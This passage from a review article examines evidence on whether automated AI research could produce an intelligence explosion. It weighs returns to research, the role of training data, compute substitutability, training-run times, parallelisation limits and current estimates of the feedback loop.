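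The evidence for such a large correction is suggestive but weak. Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million parameters, and their estimate for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Their study also leaves out post-training and stops in 2023. Epoch AI points out that capabilities have since improved during a year when training compute grew little, which these scale-dependent gains can't easily explain.

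*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and tests on a 165-million-parameter model. Three improvements that help at any scale together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold, while the Transformer gives a gain of 10-fold to 50-fold at large scale. Davidson replied that researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world can run fewer experiments at full frontier scale. Josephson answered that "small" experiments at leading companies may now use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many of the effects that matter. If so, Davidson's observation doesn't show that researchers could have kept up this progress without growing compute.

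### Better data counted as better algorithms

Estimates of software progress usually include every gain that extra compute doesn't explain. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling this remainder "algorithmic progress" is misleading, because much of it comes from better training data. Some of the apparent gain also comes from uncounted compute. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, for example, was trained this way and kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Analysts typically count only the small model's compute, which makes software progress look faster and r look higher.

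Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the gains from better data from the gains from better models. The experimenters took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text. At their largest compute budget, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, compared with 3.7-fold for better models. Most of the later collections were different selections from the same web crawl, and selecting from a fixed stock can yield only limited gains. But the models were small, and the experimenters suspect that poor data affects larger models less. They also didn't test post-training or synthetic data (training material that AI systems generate).

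If past gains came largely from finding better human-made data, progress could become harder once AI systems surpass the people who made it. Forethought agrees that this would slow an explosion but argues that progress would still accelerate. Above human level, AI systems would have to create better data from scratch, which would slow every later step by the same factor. Each step might take 50% longer than expected and still be shorter than the one before. In the growth equation, this multiplies the speed of progress by a constant, which leaves r unchanged.

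This reply works if the handicap is constant. But if data gets steadily harder to improve as AI moves further beyond human examples, β rises and r falls. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning can already produce data of better than human quality, so there is probably no hard limit at human level. This doesn't show how fast the difficulty grows beyond that level.

Forethought also suggests that AI systems might be worse at using techniques they had just invented than at using established ones. Today's models understand Transformers partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use them, and a new technique would have no comparable body of work. AI systems could generate practice material or improve their ability to learn from a few examples, but this would take time. Forethought would be surprised if all these data problems more than doubled the length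 of an explosion.

The importance of data could even help automated research. Commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that AI systems could find many improvements to data by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. Ho and Whitfill likewise think that AI systems could filter and check data and build better training environments. They therefore see a large role for data as a reason to be less confident in an explosion, but not as a decisive objection.

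### The 2026 restatement

Eth and Davidson restated their case in September 2026 in the paper by Chan and colleagues. Their co-authors included Sören Mindermann, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson now rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates from published papers instead of the adjusted range of 0.5 to 2. They conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though they acknowledge the limited data, the simplified models and most of the problems above.

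They also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.39. The growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies it by 2^0.39, about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires log₂(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and assume that the first takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time of training efficiency. The total is

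4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The weak point is the estimate of λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, as if researchers never duplicated each other's work and made each other more productive. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above one unrealistic. They attribute the high estimate to limited data and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

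If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, β falls to 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 12 doublings, or 23 months. With λ at 0.5, the speed-up takes about 44 months. The data barely constrain λ, so the 17-month estimate would be very uncertain even if r were known. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from the present pace and leaves out the initial jump in research labour.

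### Experiments that could improve the estimates

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the existing data would add little, and propose experiments instead. One experiment would measure how much software progress comes from data, by varying data and algorithms separately under controlled conditions. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment did this at small scale, and its authors suggest repeating it with larger models to see whether the relative contributions of data and algorithms change.

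Another proposal is to randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much they improve software. This would help separate the effects of research labour and compute, which is hard to do with past data because the two grew together. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make more progress without additional chips.

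They don't expect these experiments to settle the question, because testing an idea at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and very few organisations have that much. Some evidence could come from existing records, for instance by checking whether major advances come mostly from the companies with the most compute or repeatedly from the same researchers.

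## Whether fixed compute, training time or coordination would stop the acceleration

An r above one makes progress accelerate only if research labour sets the pace. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, train new systems and divide the work among themselves, and any of these could slow them down. Eth and Davidson examine two obstacles: fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. They expect both to slow progress but see plausible ways around them. Most of the later debate has been about compute.

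### Why compute could cap the pace

Machine learning researchers rarely know in advance whether a new training method will work, so they have to test it, and each test uses compute. A larger workforce could design better tests and waste fewer of them. But once AI researchers are using a fixed stock of chips as well as anyone can, adding more researchers achieves little, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and others at Epoch AI have raised this objection.

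Its force depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. At σ = 0 the two are like drivers and taxis: a hundred more drivers are no use without more taxis. Between zero and one, extra labour always helps a little, but the total gain has a ceiling. From one upwards there is no ceiling. Economists usually write this as

F = [εK^ρ + (1 − ε)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

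Here F is the effective research input, which replaces research labour in the growth equation. K is experimental compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 at the start, and ε is the weight of compute. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F approaches ε^(1/ρ) while K stays at 1. With equal weights and a σ of about 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is (1/2)^(−5) = 32, so an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however capable, would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

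| Increase in research labour | Speed-up at σ = 0.71 | Speed-up at σ = 0.83 | Speed-up at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited |

Epoch AI's researchers took a σ of about 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American factories. They argued that, with that value, an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the improvement at anywhere from 2-fold to 100-fold. None of these estimates comes from AI research, so they are a weak guide to it.

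A thirtyfold speed-up would still be enormous, but it wouldn't last, because near the ceiling more labour no longer makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for acceleration to continue on fixed compute. If σ is above one, the condition is the familiar r > 1. If σ is exactly one, it is (1 − ε) × r > 1. If σ is below one, β has to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

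Even the milder case of σ = 1, where labour can always partly replace compute, is a serious problem for the argument. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two thirds, which cuts r to a third of its value and lowers their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. To stay above one after this cut, r would have to start above 3, which by their company-based method would mean software improving more than thirtyfold a year. Eth and Davidson halve r, which is the same correction with a weight of one half, so their range of 0.5 to 2 allows for σ = 1 but not for lower values of σ.

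### Getting more from the same chips

The most important reply is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If a new training method halves the compute an experiment needs, they can run twice as many. Eth and Davidson point out that algorithmic progress has had this effect before. In the formula, K and L then both grow in proportion to A, the level of software. Doubling both inputs doubles F, so F also grows in proportion to A, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1. This holds even if labour can't replace compute at all.

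But it requires the compute needed per experiment to fall as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Suppose the number of experiments the chips can run grows only as A^s, with s below one. If σ is also below one, the scarcer input eventually limits progress, and the condition for acceleration becomes s × r > 1. With Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39, s would have to be above 0.72. The compute needed per experiment may not fall that quickly, because many experiments are training runs, and training efficiency may improve more slowly than runtime efficiency.

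Researchers could also learn more from each unit of compute by choosing experiments more carefully, extrapolating from small runs to large ones, or working on prompting and scaffolding, which need little compute. If AI researchers made every experiment ten times as informative, progress could be up to ten times faster, but compute would still limit the pace, and further acceleration would need further improvements.

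The history of AI also counts against a very low σ. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that drew researchers to deep learning, the compute available for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by perhaps three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago and extra compute should be nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying more. One answer is that the relevant input is the number of experiments close in size to a frontier model, rather than raw compute. Frontier training runs have grown at least roughly as fast as companies' total compute, so the number of these experiments that companies can run has changed much less, and the history doesn't rule out a low σ for them.

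A thought experiment supports the same point about labour. If a company had all of OpenAI's chips, but its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one, it would presumably progress much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. It would be a strange coincidence if faster and better researchers helped that much up to the level of OpenAI's current staff and hardly at all beyond it. Someone who thinks compute is the bottleneck could reply that the imaginary company would have idle chips, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more compute. Those requests suggest that compute is already scarce, but not that extra labour would soon stop helping.

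Davidson thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute is unlikely to stop an explosion early but could well stop it after software has improved by a few orders of magnitude. The table suggests that the difference between these values would show sooner than this implies. With a thousand times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83 and 32 times as fast at σ = 1. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) in under a year.

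### Measuring σ in AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on AI research. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A company trying to get the most research for its money would respond by buying more compute per employee, and σ can be estimated from the size of that response. They found that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. A σ of 2.58 would mean that labour can easily replace compute.

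They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, defined as a constant times its research compute divided by its frontier training compute. Compute got cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive. Companies nevertheless put a growing share of their spending into compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the case of the drivers and taxis.

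Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the very close fit is not evidence for the result. The ratio may be far off even for OpenAI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the company's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they priced compute.

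The disagreement depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research might improve their methods. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer could use each efficiency gain to train a more capable model, but near-frontier experiments would then need as much compute as before. It could instead hold capability constant for a while and let both training runs and experiments shrink, which would produce a much larger AI workforce before the developer tried to make the next big advance in capability.

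Cunningham and colleagues describe another way compute could limit progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms are worth much more at large scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only until they catch up with the available training compute, after which capability stops rising however good the research is. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because companies kept scaling up. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find more algorithms that suit the scale they have.

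### Training time

A developer with enough compute for experiments still has to train each new generation of models, and according to Chan and colleagues, a frontier training run can take three months or more. At that rate there would be at most four generations a year, however fast the AI researchers worked.

Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient algorithms could make training runs shorter and shorter. Suppose the first run takes two months, and each later run takes a fraction k of the time of the one before it. All the runs together then take

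2 + 2k + 2k² + … = 2 / (1 − k) months

If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes k times as long as the one before, the total training time approaches 20 months when k is 0.9 and 8 months when k is 0.75. At k = 0.9, the tenth run takes about 24 days, and the first ten take 13 months instead of the 20 they would take if every run lasted two months. If runs shorten in this way, training time delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it.

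To keep training time from stopping the acceleration, developers have to spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs instead of more capable models. On fixed chips, cutting a run by 10% uses up about 0.15 of a doubling in training efficiency, so if efficiency doubles between generations, about 85% of the gain is left for capability. Repeatedly shortening runs is harder. Developers could avoid some full training runs by repeatedly improving the same model after training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

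Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects training times to reach a floor. Ord analyses the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI improves AI. The standard growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so it predicts that software becomes infinitely good at a finite date whenever r stays above one. With separate generations, this can happen only if infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Generation times that shrink by a constant fraction, as in the calculation above, add up to a finite total, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, even though they also approach zero. Any minimum generation time would therefore prevent this, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

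Even after generation times stop falling, progress would keep accelerating if each generation improved software by a larger percentage than the one before. Ord finds it quite plausible, however, that the percentage would stay about the same. Progress would then accelerate while generation times were falling, continue at a steady but very fast exponential rate, and finally level off. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffolding, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model doesn't change. Even without any acceleration, research that ran ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year, which Ord considers dangerous.

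### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If a robot factory hired every engineer in the world, its productivity would still not double in the next ten minutes, because people have to find, install and test improvements, often one after another. The growth equation has no such limit, because each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, so enough researchers can produce any pace.

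Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. Progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, research labour or parallelization technology. In the past labour was usually scarcer, but full automation could make parallelization technology the scarcer of the two.

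If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual analysis still applies. If it improves more slowly than labour grows but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising. In this model, an r below one still rules out an explosion, but an r above one no longer guarantees one. The historical estimates of r provide little evidence about how quickly the limit on parallel work would rise, because that limit was seldom the main constraint when people did the research.

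AI research has both kinds of limit that Trammell describes. Many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments at once without making each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. They would have some advantages over people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without a training period. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in the number who can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, however.

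Hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit on parallel work rises. Trammell suggests giving AI teams of increasing size a fixed period to make a small language model more efficient to train. This would test at what team size additional agents stop helping, and whether better coordination tools change that size. The limit matters less if each AI researcher becomes more intelligent, because progress then depends less on adding researchers.

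### Tasks that AI can't do

All these arguments assume that AI can do every research task. If people still had to do the last 5%, research could go at most 20 times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. If people had to do only 1%, the limit would be 100 times, so progress can keep accelerating as long as automation spreads fast enough.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, using a model of the whole economy. They calculate that automating just 13% of tasks in every sector could eventually lead to explosive growth. The 13% comes from a version of the model with σ = 1 between tasks done by AI and tasks done by people, so slow human work can never become a hard limit. When they allow for such limits, explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In their model, the economy can also build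 more and better chips, so the results don't show that software alone could produce explosive growth with fixed compute. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow research.

Even without a human bottleneck, AI might be good at improving only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which two necessary processes each use compute and AI can improve only one. If both start with equal amounts of compute, eliminating one's compute use only doubles overall efficiency. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Progress could therefore be rapid at first but soon stall.

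### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback is now, while research is only partly automated. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They assume that software efficiency and research inputs both grow threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. Historical data suggest that increasing training compute about 2.7-fold raises the index by 6.5 points, and they assume an equal gain in efficiency has the same effect. The feedback can then sustain an acceleration if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

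Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025, when Anthropic introduced its coding agent, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they think each new point now raises productivity more than earlier ones did.

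The result depends heavily on the assumed r. If software improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research inputs still grow threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research inputs may now be growing more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

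Cunningham and Whitfill discussed possible bottlenecks in data, compute and experiments in a research note for METR. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and wrote that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".
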